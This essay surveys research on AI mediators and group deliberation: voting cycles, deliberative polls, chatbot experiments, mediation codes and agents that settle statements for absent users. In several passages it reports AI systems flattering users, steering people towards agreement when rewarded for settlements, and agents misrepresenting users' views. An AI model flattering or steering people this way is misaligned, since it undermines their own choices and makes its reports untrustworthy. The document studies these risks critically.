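Joan and Iris prefer A to B. Joan and Sue prefer B to C. Sue and Iris prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, which means that whatever the group chooses, two of the three would rather have something else. If a chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order. The Schulze method doesn't help because all three majorities are the same size, two to one.

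Now suppose they talk, and agree that the main question is how much say 16-year-olds should have. That puts the options on a line from no say (A) to some say (B) to a full say (C). If Iris accepts this as the main question, she will prefer some say to none, and her ranking becomes C, B, A. The others don't change theirs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Sue | B, C, A | B, C, A |
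| Iris | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| A against B | A wins (Joan, Iris) | B wins (Sue, Iris) |
| B against C | B wins (Joan, Sue) | B wins (Joan, Sue) |
| C against A | C wins (Sue, Iris) | C wins (Sue, Iris) |

B now beats both other options, so it wins whatever order the chair chooses for the votes. But the three people still have different favourites, the same ones as before.

Their rankings have become *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a shared line and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters all have such rankings on the same line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Joan also no longer has any reason to pretend that she wants a voting age of 21, because Sue would still be the middle voter.

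The line has a drawback, though. Iris had a real objection to B, and the new ranking is an improvement only if she has decided that the objection matters less than she thought. If the mediator left it out of the summary, the group would have a stable winner but understand Iris less well, whereas the cycle would at least have shown that there were two questions to settle.

### What deliberation did to thirteen issues

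List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion moves groups towards such a line in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia, which covered 13 issues in total. People ranked three to five options on each issue before and after deliberating. A group of a few hundred will hardly ever fit one line perfectly, so the researchers looked for the line that fitted the most people and recorded the share it fitted. To measure agreement separately, they squared the share of people who put each option first and added up the squares, which gives 1 if everybody has the same favourite.

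On average, the share of people who fitted a common line rose by 10.1 percentage points. Agreement fell slightly, by 0.046, and rose on only four of the 13 issues. The clearest case was a poll of 132 people in New Haven about whether towns should share their property-tax revenue. The share who fitted a single line running from full local control to compulsory sharing rose from 51.5% to 80.3%, while the agreement score barely moved, from 0.318 to 0.308. People's favourite options varied about as much as before, but far more people placed the options in the same order along that line.

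People might fit a line for other reasons, such as copying the rankings of politicians they like without understanding anything better. But the rise was 14.7 points among those who did best on factual questions afterwards and 5.2 points among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed the local airport first. In each half, the rise on tax sharing came largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

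The effect averaged 14.1 points on issues that had received little public attention, but disappeared (−0.6) on the three that people had already argued about a great deal: the airport, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state. On those three, the better-informed participants still moved towards a common line, while the less informed moved away from one. This is a serious limit for mediators, because people presumably want them most for old disputes. Nine of the 13 issues came from polls for Texas electricity companies, and all the polls used human moderators, balanced briefings and a weekend of discussion. An AI mediator with an hour and no experts might achieve much less.

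The Australian poll also shows that the choice of line matters. The country was about to vote on replacing the Queen with a president appointed by parliament. Before the discussion, the line that fitted most people had a directly elected president in the middle, and that option beat the others. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and won. By then it was the first choice of nearly two thirds of those who named one, so the new line alone didn't decide the result. But Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that politicians had shaped the old line, because monarchists and supporters of direct election had together attacked the appointed president as a "politician's republic".

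An AI that summarizes a debate could do the same by accident. B is the natural compromise if the AI tells Joan, Sue and Iris that the question is how much say 16-year-olds should have, but it is at one end if the AI tells them the question is whether all voters should have equal rights. Dryzek and Niemeyer want participants to discover the line themselves rather than have an observer specify it, so a mediator should at least offer its line as a suggestion and ask whose views don't fit it.

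### Making conflict less destructive

A group can know exactly what it disagrees about and still have a destructive conflict. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on AI and conflict, borrows a second aim from peacebuilding. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) describes conflict transformation, which aims to make conflict more constructive rather than suppress or eliminate it. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, 2023) explains that constructive conflict can be part of important changes in society, while in destructive conflict people's positions become tied to their identities and harder to resolve.

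The first of these papers is about recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. A talk by Stray (2023) in *Orienting AI Toward Peace* extends the idea to chatbots and summaries. It contrasts conflict transformation with conflict resolution, and quotes a concern that resolution can become a way to "get rid of conflict" when people are raising legitimate issues. *Bridging Systems* adopts the same goal for bridging software, and says that bridging does not mean "making everyone believe the same things".

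Mouffe's distinction between enemies and adversaries is similar, but Stray adds a way to put the idea into practice. Designers should keep measuring hostility, for example with the feeling thermometer, and change the product when it increases hostility. They should also not assume that exposure to the other side is enough, because in some conditions it increases polarization. This is a reason for a mediator not to simply forward Iris's angriest paragraph to Joan to help her understand Iris.

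But a low score for hostility can't be the whole aim. Joan could feel warmly towards Iris because they have stopped talking about politics. Conflict transformation requires them to keep arguing about the voting age, so anyone who measures it has to check whether they still are.

### Experiments with AI

Argyle and colleagues ran their trial in October 2022 with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. They put 1,574 Americans into online chats about gun laws, each with someone who disagreed. In half of the chats, one person regularly received three suggested rewordings of a message before sending it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged it as legitimate ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was more polite. People accepted two thirds of the suggestions.

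Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect and listen to opponents in general, or about 6 points higher if the chat lasted long enough for all the planned suggestions. Views on gun laws shifted a little in all the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it, which is what supporters of aiming at understanding want. The researchers found no trace of the benefits nearly three months later, probably because one short chat is too little to change people for long.

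Newer work has looked at what people say to each other, not only how they feel about it. Li and colleagues placed 1,173 people in 391 groups of three to discuss US policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, each group used the reflection chatbot, reflected in writing or watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored every relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, which includes how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments and try to build consensus.

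Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video. This is a modest difference, with about 62% of the chatbot groups scoring above the typical video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing. Written reflection brought no detectable improvement over the video. The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start, but it made no difference in groups whose members were all on one side.

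The chatbot made people change their minds earlier, but not more overall. Before meeting the group, 30.1% of people who used the chatbot changed their answer, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote and 17.4% of those who watched the video. Chatbot users then moved less during the discussion than people who had watched the video. Written reflection left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, perhaps because thinking alone mostly lets people rehearse what they already believe.

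A Stanford working paper, *Beyond argumentation*, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI used Socratic questions to have people spell out the arguments for their positions. In the first experiment, on gun restrictions related to mental health, this moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, help with managing emotions, or an AI that only corrected grammar did. In the second, on abortion, handguns and voter ID, people with extreme views also gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Only some of the effects remained after a month.

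The text of the conversations suggests that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. This supports the idea that convergence can be a by-product of understanding. But the effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, had little contact with the other party and tended to follow cues from political leaders. Some of them may have been hearing the other side properly for the first time, while others may have been easy to persuade. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry about this ambiguity. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, but people can still feel in control when they are following a hint.

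### Is understanding too hard to measure?

A designer might accept all this and still prefer to aim for agreement because it is easy to count. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that technology might optimize the search for consensus but can't by itself optimize deliberation.

Parts of understanding are measurable, however. Anyone with people's rankings can calculate how many fit a common line, as List and colleagues did. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue in *The Ends of Deliberation* that researchers can study both meta-consensus and "inter-subjective rationality" empirically. Inter-subjective rationality roughly means that people with similar values and beliefs also want similar things. None of these measures is perfect, since a group can fit a line because its members all follow the same leaders. But agreement is no easier to interpret, even though it is easier to count, as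 the move from 7 to 4 shows.

A more troublesome objection is that if people rate a conversation highly because everyone was polite, a mediator trained on those ratings will learn to make people polite. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. They want AI moderators to keep discussion civil without suppressing real differences, but a satisfaction score doesn't show whether a moderator has done so.

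The experiment by Argyle and colleagues is open to this objection. Two fifths of the accepted rewordings were the "more polite" kind, and the researchers measured quality by asking whether people felt heard and respected. They checked that the rewordings stayed on the same topics, but a rewording can stay on the topic of background checks and still soften a demand into a preference. The restatements are also odd because Joan may feel that Iris has understood her when a language model wrote the sentence and Iris only clicked on it. Still, the people who received the suggestions also became more willing to hear opponents out, so they seem to have done more than click.

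The study by Li and colleagues is less open to this objection, because its index also scores the reasons people give. The chatbot's clearest advantage over written reflection was in how well people justified their claims. But the index also includes respect and efforts to build consensus, so a group can raise its score partly by being agreeable. The same model, Google's Gemma 4, also both coached the participants and graded their discussions. People who spend seven minutes talking to Gemma might pick up habits that it scores highly. Its scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human judgments of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

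As a tougher test, a mediator could ask Joan to write the best case for votes at 16 before the final vote, then ask Iris and a few other supporters to mark it without knowing who wrote it. Joan wouldn't get a high mark just for being polite if she had missed the point about taxation. She could pass and still vote against the change, and the mediator would count that as a success.

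## The case for letting the participants set the aim

A mediator that asks Joan to write the best case for votes at 16 has decided that she ought to understand it. She may have wanted something else, such as a joint position before Thursday's meeting, or a short note on where she and Iris differ so that other people can decide. The three views so far all choose an aim on the participants' behalf. Professional mediators, at least in their official rules, let the people in a dispute decide what the mediation is for. Those people have to live with the result, and they usually know better than a mediator whether they need a signed agreement or just an explanation.

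### What the professional rules require

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) is a code shared by three American professional bodies, the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Its first standard is party self-determination, the principle that the people in a dispute, not the mediator, decide the process and the outcome. The code defines this as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". Parties can exercise it at any stage, including when they choose a mediator, design the process or leave. The purposes of mediation listed in the code include clarifying issues, understanding different perspectives and reaching agreements "when desired".

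Mediators must not undermine the parties' self-determination to get "higher settlement rates" or bigger fees, or because of pressure from courts and the organizations that run mediation programmes. They should also refuse any fee that depends on the result. An AI mediator earns no fee, but training that rewards it for agreement has much the same effect as a fee that depends on the result.

The second standard, impartiality, means freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice. A mediator who can't be impartial has to withdraw. But an AI could treat Joan and Iris alike and still press both towards a deal, so the rules on settlement rates and fees matter at least as much here.

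The Model Standards don't have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them. They also acknowledge that a mediator can't guarantee that anyone's choice is free and informed, and may have to balance the parties' wishes about the process against the duty to run it properly. Materials for a spring 2026 summit, *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2026), use the same wording on self-determination.

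### Three styles of mediation

Mediators disagree about how to put this principle into practice. Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, proposed a grid for classifying mediators, partly to help people choose one. Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* describes its two axes. The better-known axis runs from facilitative mediators, who help the parties negotiate, to evaluative mediators, who assess the matters in dispute. The other runs from narrow goals, such as deciding how much one party should pay the other, to broad ones, such as improving conditions in a whole industry.

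Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, add a style with a different idea of success. The three styles would handle the dispute over the basketball jersey roughly like this:

| Style | What the mediator might do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Tell the seller that the listing was unclear and a court would probably order a refund | A settlement close to what the law would give each side |
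| Facilitative | Ask why each side cares about the refund and the reviews, and help them look for a trade | A settlement that meets both sides' needs |
| Transformative | Help each side work out what they want and, if they are willing, take in the other's view | A less destructive conflict, with or without a settlement |

According to Bush and Folger, the worst thing about a conflict is how it makes people behave. They feel weak and confused, which makes them defensive and hostile, and the hostility makes the other person feel weaker too. A transformative mediator supports *empowerment*, in which a person becomes clearer and more confident about their own choices, and *recognition*, in which they become more open to the other person's perspective. The mediator must not try to make these changes happen, because that would take control away from the parties. Bush and Folger expect people who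 have changed in these ways to find acceptable terms by themselves, if such terms exist.

Transformative mediation gives the parties full control over the outcome but less control over the aim. Bush and Folger think people most want a mediator's help with how they are treating each other, although people "may not express this in so many words". A seller who says he only wants to agree on a price might reasonably feel that such a mediator isn't listening. If participants set the aim, they should also be able to choose the style of mediation.

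Participants may also want to change the aim partway through a mediation. Bush and Folger argue that a mediator can practise only one approach coherently at a time, but ADR Times' *The Riskin Grid* mentions a videotaped Harvard study in which skilled mediators changed their behaviour within a single mediation. Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* calls the usual models "very misleading". An AI can change style as soon as someone tells it to, so it matters who is allowed to instruct it.

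### AI mediators in private disputes

In most experiments on private disputes, researchers have chosen the mediator's aim for the participants. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch had 164 people play the seller of the jersey, while OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator running on GPT-5 models, a human mediator recruited online, or no mediator.

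Someone walked away without a deal in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI did seem to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 just before it spoke to 0.18 just after, while human mediators made no significant difference. A language model scored the emotions, though, and its scores correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but not for fear (0.03).

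The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Trades can help when the two sides have different priorities, which each side expresses by dividing 100 points among the issues. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping a negative review of the seller online. Suppose a seller gives 20 points to refusing the refund and 50 to getting that review removed. If the seller refunds the money and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points from these two issues and the seller gets 50. If neither gives way, the buyer gets 14 and the seller gets 20. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The result for both sides' combined points fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

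Hale and Gratch suggest that the AI is an evaluative mediator because it tends to make proposals. "Directive", the word Riskin substituted for "evaluative" in 2003, seems more accurate, since the AI proposed deals without necessarily judging who was right.

Nobody in the experiment could choose an aim other than settlement. The AI's instructions were to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". Human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 only if the two sides settled, a kind of payment the Model Standards advise against. Sellers who walked away lost their bonus, and the researchers scored the result as zero points. In one published exchange, a seller offers a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey, then decides not to deal with customers who behave like this one. Under the study's scoring, that counts as a failure, but a real shopkeeper might think it was the right decision.

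Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus studied an earlier stage in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. An AI or a professional mediator spent eight to ten minutes preparing each of 38 students for a dispute with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Students' trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. But 36.6% of the AI's messages contained something affirming, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a 5-point scale), while those prepared by a professional rated them as less important (−0.36).

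Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI's users became more entrenched, though the sample is too small to be sure. Whether entrenchment is bad depends on the aim. It may have helped a student who wanted to find out what she would never give up, but it may also have made agreement harder for a student who wanted a deal.

The harm from flattery is clearer when only one side consults the AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who received flattering advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it than people who received more critical advice. The difference was 28% when they read a hypothetical chat and 10% when they chatted with the AI themselves. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. Some users may want flattery, but self-determination doesn't give one person the right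 to set the aim for both. A chatbot that only one partner consults is that partner's adviser, even if both partners call it a mediator.

### When somebody else commissions the mediator

A mediator often has a client besides the people in the dispute. An online marketplace saves staff time whenever a buyer and seller settle. An employer may want to resolve a complaint before it reaches a lawyer, and a government may want a statement it can present as the public's view. These aims aren't improper, and not every client measures success by settlements. The US Postal Service chose transformative mediation for its workplace conflicts, and its *Transformative mediation* includes the principle that "small steps count" when people gain in empowerment or recognition.

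When the mediator runs on a commercial model, the model maker's rules affect whose aim prevails. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Users may not know what the developer's instructions are, and "their goals may not align with the developer's goals". So if a marketplace instructs the model to close disputes, and a buyer says she only wants the seller to understand what went wrong, the marketplace's instruction takes priority.

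OpenAI limits what developers can ask for. It commits to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance that includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and helping them make their own decisions. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers may not pretend the AI is neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

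OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the ranking by appealing to "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The company doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. By that reasoning, a model shouldn't set out to reduce disagreement just because society seems too divided, but a developer could still instruct it to. OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do, not neutrality.

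These rules do more to prevent hidden agendas than open ones. A marketplace could probably comply by telling its customers that the assistant's purpose is to reach a settlement. That is fair enough if customers can easily go elsewhere, but much less fair if the assistant is their only way to ask for a refund.

Two users who disagree create another problem. In the October 2025 text, when two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This rule makes sense when one person has changed their mind. But if Joan and Iris are typing into the same chat, a literal reading would let whoever wrote last set the aim. A developer can avoid this by telling the model to change the aim only when both agree.

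### Aims that come from training

Participants can't freely choose a system's aim if training has already fixed what it does. Even if Joan and Iris ask the Habermas Machine for an accurate record of their dispute, it will select whichever text it predicts they will rank highest.

General-purpose chatbots are more flexible. Bergen and Kraus's system had a separate module that was supposed to reject any reply that merely validated the user, but more than a third of its messages were still affirming. After the researchers instructed the chatbot to challenge vague answers, raise the roommates' perspective and ask what the user would do if the plan failed, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate in the first study.

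Instructions can therefore change a chatbot's habits, but they don't always work the first time. Users of the first version often noted that it was "too positive", and the researchers learned how large the problem was by counting the affirming messages. Somebody who types "don't just agree with me" may notice if the flattery continues, but can't easily measure it or compare it with a professional's. Before offering a choice of aims, a developer should run the same disputes under each one and check that the mediator behaves differently. For example, if people have asked the mediator for a record, it should propose far fewer deals.

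### Agreements made by AI representatives

On *Habermolt*, people may not be present when their AI agents settle on a statement. Each user sets a "heartbeat", which determines how often their agent looks for new deliberations, and the agent joins those for which it decides it knows enough about the user. Users may be unaware of most of the deliberations their agents join. When somebody adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and recalculates the winner, so the "consensus" can change even if none of those users has looked at it.

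The agents' opinions may also be partly the model's own. The developers scored how similar the opinions within the same deliberation were, with higher scores meaning more similar texts. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote alone and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic, although only 33 opinions were written after an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that had more information about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

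Users can correct all this, and the platform sends them a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions, chosen because it risks misrepresenting them. But very few have ever revised an opinion. The others may be satisfied, or may never have checked. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not the ones it has already submitted.

People often let others negotiate for them, and there is nothing wrong with that. A lawyer can work out a settlement while the client is on holiday, but the client still has to approve it. By the Model Standards' definition, Habermolt's users make a choice about the process when they set up an agent, but most make no informed choice about the outcome. The winning statement is better described as a prediction of what they would accept than as their agreement. It could become their agreement if they read and approved it, which would take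 a few minutes and still leave the slower work to the agents.

### Where self-determination runs into trouble

Participants may want different things. If Iris wants an agreement and Joan only wants a record, Joan gets her way, because Iris can't agree on her own. This favours whoever is happy with things as they are. A seller who already has the buyer's money could spend months "exploring perspectives". The buyer therefore needs a quick way out of mediation, for example to a small claims court. (Legal critics of settlement have a broader version of this worry.)

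A choice that suits the participants may also harm people who aren't there. Trading the refund for the review gives the buyer and seller over 100 points between them, but future customers lose a warning that may have been accurate. A mediator that maximizes the two parties' points has no reason to mention that loss. Bush and Folger describe "activist" mediators who try to protect even outsiders from unfairness. The Model Standards tell mediators to consider stopping if they learn of domestic abuse or if someone is using the mediation to further a crime, but impose no general duty to people outside the dispute.

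Self-determination is a much stronger argument in a private dispute, where the parties bear most of the consequences, than in public deliberation, where nearly everyone affected is absent. Five people discussing the voting age can decide what they want from their conversation, but they can't decide for the whole country that no decision is needed. A government that convenes a citizens' assembly to get recommendations is responsible to everyone who wasn't selected, so it has a legitimate say in the assembly's task. The members should still be free to leave or to report that they couldn't agree.

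Asking people for their aim doesn't remove the mediator's influence either, because somebody has to write the options and choose a default for people who don't answer. Habermolt's experience suggests that many people will leave a default alone. Legal News points out that parties want to believe a mediator's suggestions about the future. An AI that mentions how well most settlements turn out could easily tip an undecided person towards settling, even without manipulating anyone.

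### A possible procedure

A mediator could reduce most of these problems by following a few steps:

1. It tells everyone who commissioned it, what its training or instructions reward, and what the commissioner will see. A sensible limit comes from the Model Standards, under which a mediator may report whether the parties turned up and whether they reached a resolution, but should not tell outsiders how they behaved.
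2. It asks each person privately whether they want an agreement, a better understanding, a record of their differences or something else, with no option already selected. It also asks whether they would like it to suggest solutions.
3. With their permission, it shows each person the other's answer. It starts with an aim that both accept and changes it only if both agree.
4. It asks for the participants' own proposals before offering any. This follows research for the Maryland courts, which, as Legal News reports, recommends drawing solutions out of the participants.
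5. Anyone can stop at any time without a penalty. The mediator then drafts a list of what they agree on and what they still dispute, and each person corrects it.
6. Afterwards, it asks each person whether they got what they came for, and its developers judge it by the answers instead of the settlement rate.

If Iris asks for an agreement and Joan for a record, they would start with the record. While checking it, they might notice that both would accept a trial in local elections. The mediator could then ask Joan whether she wants to try for an agreement. If she says no, the session ends, with Joan satisfied and Iris disappointed. A mediator rewarded for settlements would have a reason to ask Joan again.

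## Does good deliberation reduce disagreement?

Developers could defend rewarding a mediator for agreement by arguing that people who deliberate well usually end up closer together. If they do, convergence could be a sign of good deliberation, and a mediator that produced none would probably be doing something wrong. Otherwise, scoring mediators on convergence would measure the wrong thing.

Deliberative polls are a useful test of whether good deliberation reduces disagreement, because their organizers work hard on the quality of the discussion and don't ask participants to agree.

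### Groups of like-minded people

Much of the evidence that discussion makes people more extreme comes from groups whose members already lean the same way. Such groups tend to move further in that direction, according to *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999). People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 8, a group with a median of 6 before the discussion will usually settle on 7, and a group that starts at 3 will usually settle on 2.

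In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. According to Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie's working paper of the same name, members of each group also agreed more with each other afterwards, while the views of the two cities moved further apart.

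So group polarization can reduce disagreement within each group while increasing it overall. Suppose three opponents of votes at 16 start at 2, 3 and 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, and three supporters start at 6, 7 and 8. The two groups meet separately, after which the opponents are all at 2 and the supporters all at 8. The variance within each group falls from 1 to 0, but the variance across all six people rises from 5.6 to 10.8. A developer who scored each session separately would see disagreement disappear in both and miss the overall increase.

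Sunstein (2000) accepts that the groups in deliberative polls, which are mixed and get balanced information, don't systematically polarize. He attributes this to the setting, in which organizers present material on every issue.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of this deliberative poll, called America in One Room.

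The organizers designed the event to counter two causes of group polarization. Like-minded people mostly hear arguments for their own side, so the organizers gave everyone the best arguments for and against each proposal, let them question experts who disagreed, and randomly assigned them to moderated groups of about 13. People also adjust their views to fit in with their group, so the organizers held no votes or shows of hands and collected final answers in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 other voters answered essentially the same questions over the same period without attending.

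The discussions covered 47 proposals. On 26 of them, the parties started out sharply opposed, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together on 22 of these 26. Democrats also rated Republicans 13 points more warmly on the feeling thermometer than before, and Republicans rated Democrats 14 points more warmly, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

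However, the two parties rarely moved toward each other. On 21 of the 26 proposals, only one party moderated its position, by the researchers' count. One proposal would force undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the US legally. Republican support for it fell from 79% to 40%, while Democratic opposition grew from 63% to 78%. Another would have the government fund a bond for every newborn child. Democratic support fell from 62% to 21% and Republican support from 15% to 5%, so the gap narrowed as both parties moved against the idea.

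The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, on which they had been less divided to begin with. This fits the researchers' expectations, since they had predicted only that deliberation would bring people together where they had formed partisan views without seriously considering the other side's arguments. Joan and Iris may already know each other's arguments well, in which case a good discussion has less to correct.

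The changes in policy views also faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. Positions on the 26 proposals had moved a long way back, and the differences from the control group "appear to wash out". CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, says that a small difference remained. Some other effects lasted. A year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group, and the researchers attribute the gap to greater political engagement. A survey on the last day in Dallas would have shown the parties converging, but not the more durable change in voting preference.

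### Eighty studies

The wider research is split almost evenly. Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 studies of everything from 40-minute discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion reduced polarization in 31 of them and increased it in 29. The remaining studies found no effect or no consistent direction. The results depended heavily on the kind of discussion and on what the researchers measured:

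| Type of study | Number of studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Polarization of opinions | 53 | 42% | 34% |
| Affective polarization | 24 | 25% | 54% |

Caluwaerts and colleagues conclude that discussions reduce polarization when they follow the principles of deliberative democracy, such as mixed groups and independent facilitation. This conclusion is the best evidence that convergence could be a sign of good deliberation, but about a quarter of the studies with facilitators found that polarization rose.

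The comparison is also harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the studies differ in many ways at once. Political scientists, who more often use facilitators and briefings, found a fall in 59% of their studies, compared with 16% for social psychologists, who often give small groups a short puzzle to solve. The reviewers suspect that researchers in each discipline may also be more likely to publish the results they expect. They also suggest that a facilitator may convey the researchers' hopes to the group, which is a particular risk with an AI instructed to seek agreement.

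"Polarization" also doesn't always mean more disagreement. Of the 53 studies of opinions, 27 looked at groups moving towards one extreme, as in Colorado, and the members of such a group may agree more than they did before. The even split therefore doesn't measure how often disagreement rose or fell. It also provides little evidence about lasting effects, since nearly nine in ten of the studies measured effects only immediately after the discussion.

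### Changing minds without converging

*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by examining a single format, the deliberative poll. It covers the small groups in 21 polls, for a total of 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue.

People changed their minds a good deal, by an average of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the groups hardly converged. The standard deviation fell in 59.5% of cases, and the average fall was only 0.013. In a typical group of 20, two people at opposite ends of the scale could cause a fall of that size by each moving 0.1 towards the middle.

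Luskin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways discussion changes people's positions. Some people want approval and dislike open disagreement, so they drift towards the rest of the group, which should regularly produce convergence. Others weigh the arguments and move towards the position they would hold with all the relevant information and unlimited time to think. Those better-informed positions may be closer together or further apart than the ones people started with.

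Suppose Joan is at 1 because she has only ever heard arguments against letting 16-year-olds vote, while Sue is at 5 because she has never thought about it. A good discussion might move Joan to 3 and Sue to 9. Weighing the arguments will bring a group together if most of its members are like Joan, but spread it out if most are like Sue.

By this reasoning, strong convergence in group after group would be a warning sign, because it would suggest that people were conforming. If organizers ask a group to reach a consensus, Luskin and colleagues consider it "hardly surprising or informative" when the group comes close to one. The same applies to an AI mediator that keeps revising a text until everybody can accept it.

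Their further claim, that the weak convergence in deliberative polls suggests good deliberation, is less secure. It assumes that people like Joan and people like Sue are about equally common. Random changes in people's answers would also produce weak convergence.

### What happens when people only answer twice

Goyal and colleagues had a large control group, which most studies of discussion lack. Their two polls, both organized with Meta, covered safety in virtual worlds (32 countries, 2022) and generative AI (four countries, 2023). The organizers randomly assigned some people to deliberate and others only to fill in the same questionnaire twice, with no briefing or discussion.

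| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, survey only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, survey only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Questions asked | 71 | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Share of questions on which variance fell | 61% | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |

Disagreement fell on almost every question among people who had not discussed anything. Survey researchers call this kind of effect *panel conditioning*, meaning that answering a questionnaire once changes how people answer it the next time, perhaps because the questions make them think.

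In 2022, variance fell on most questions among the deliberators, but it typically fell further among people who just answered the questionnaire again. Compared with that second group, deliberation left people slightly further apart, though anyone who had surveyed only the deliberators might well have credited the discussion with reducing disagreement. In 2023, deliberation reduced disagreement slightly more than answering again did. A developer who had tested both in 2022 and kept whichever reduced variance more would have chosen the second questionnaire over the discussions.

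In 2022, deliberation on the same platform brought the same people closer together on some questions and moved them further apart on others. Variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions among the deliberators, compared with two among the controls.

A claim that extreme participants moderated their views needs a control group too. People who tick 10 can't go higher the second time, and some only ticked it carelessly. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly people at the ends of the scale moved back towards the average. The score was 0.59 for deliberators and 0.58 for controls in 2022, and 0.56 and 0.53 in 2023, so the apparent moderation was almost as large without any discussion.

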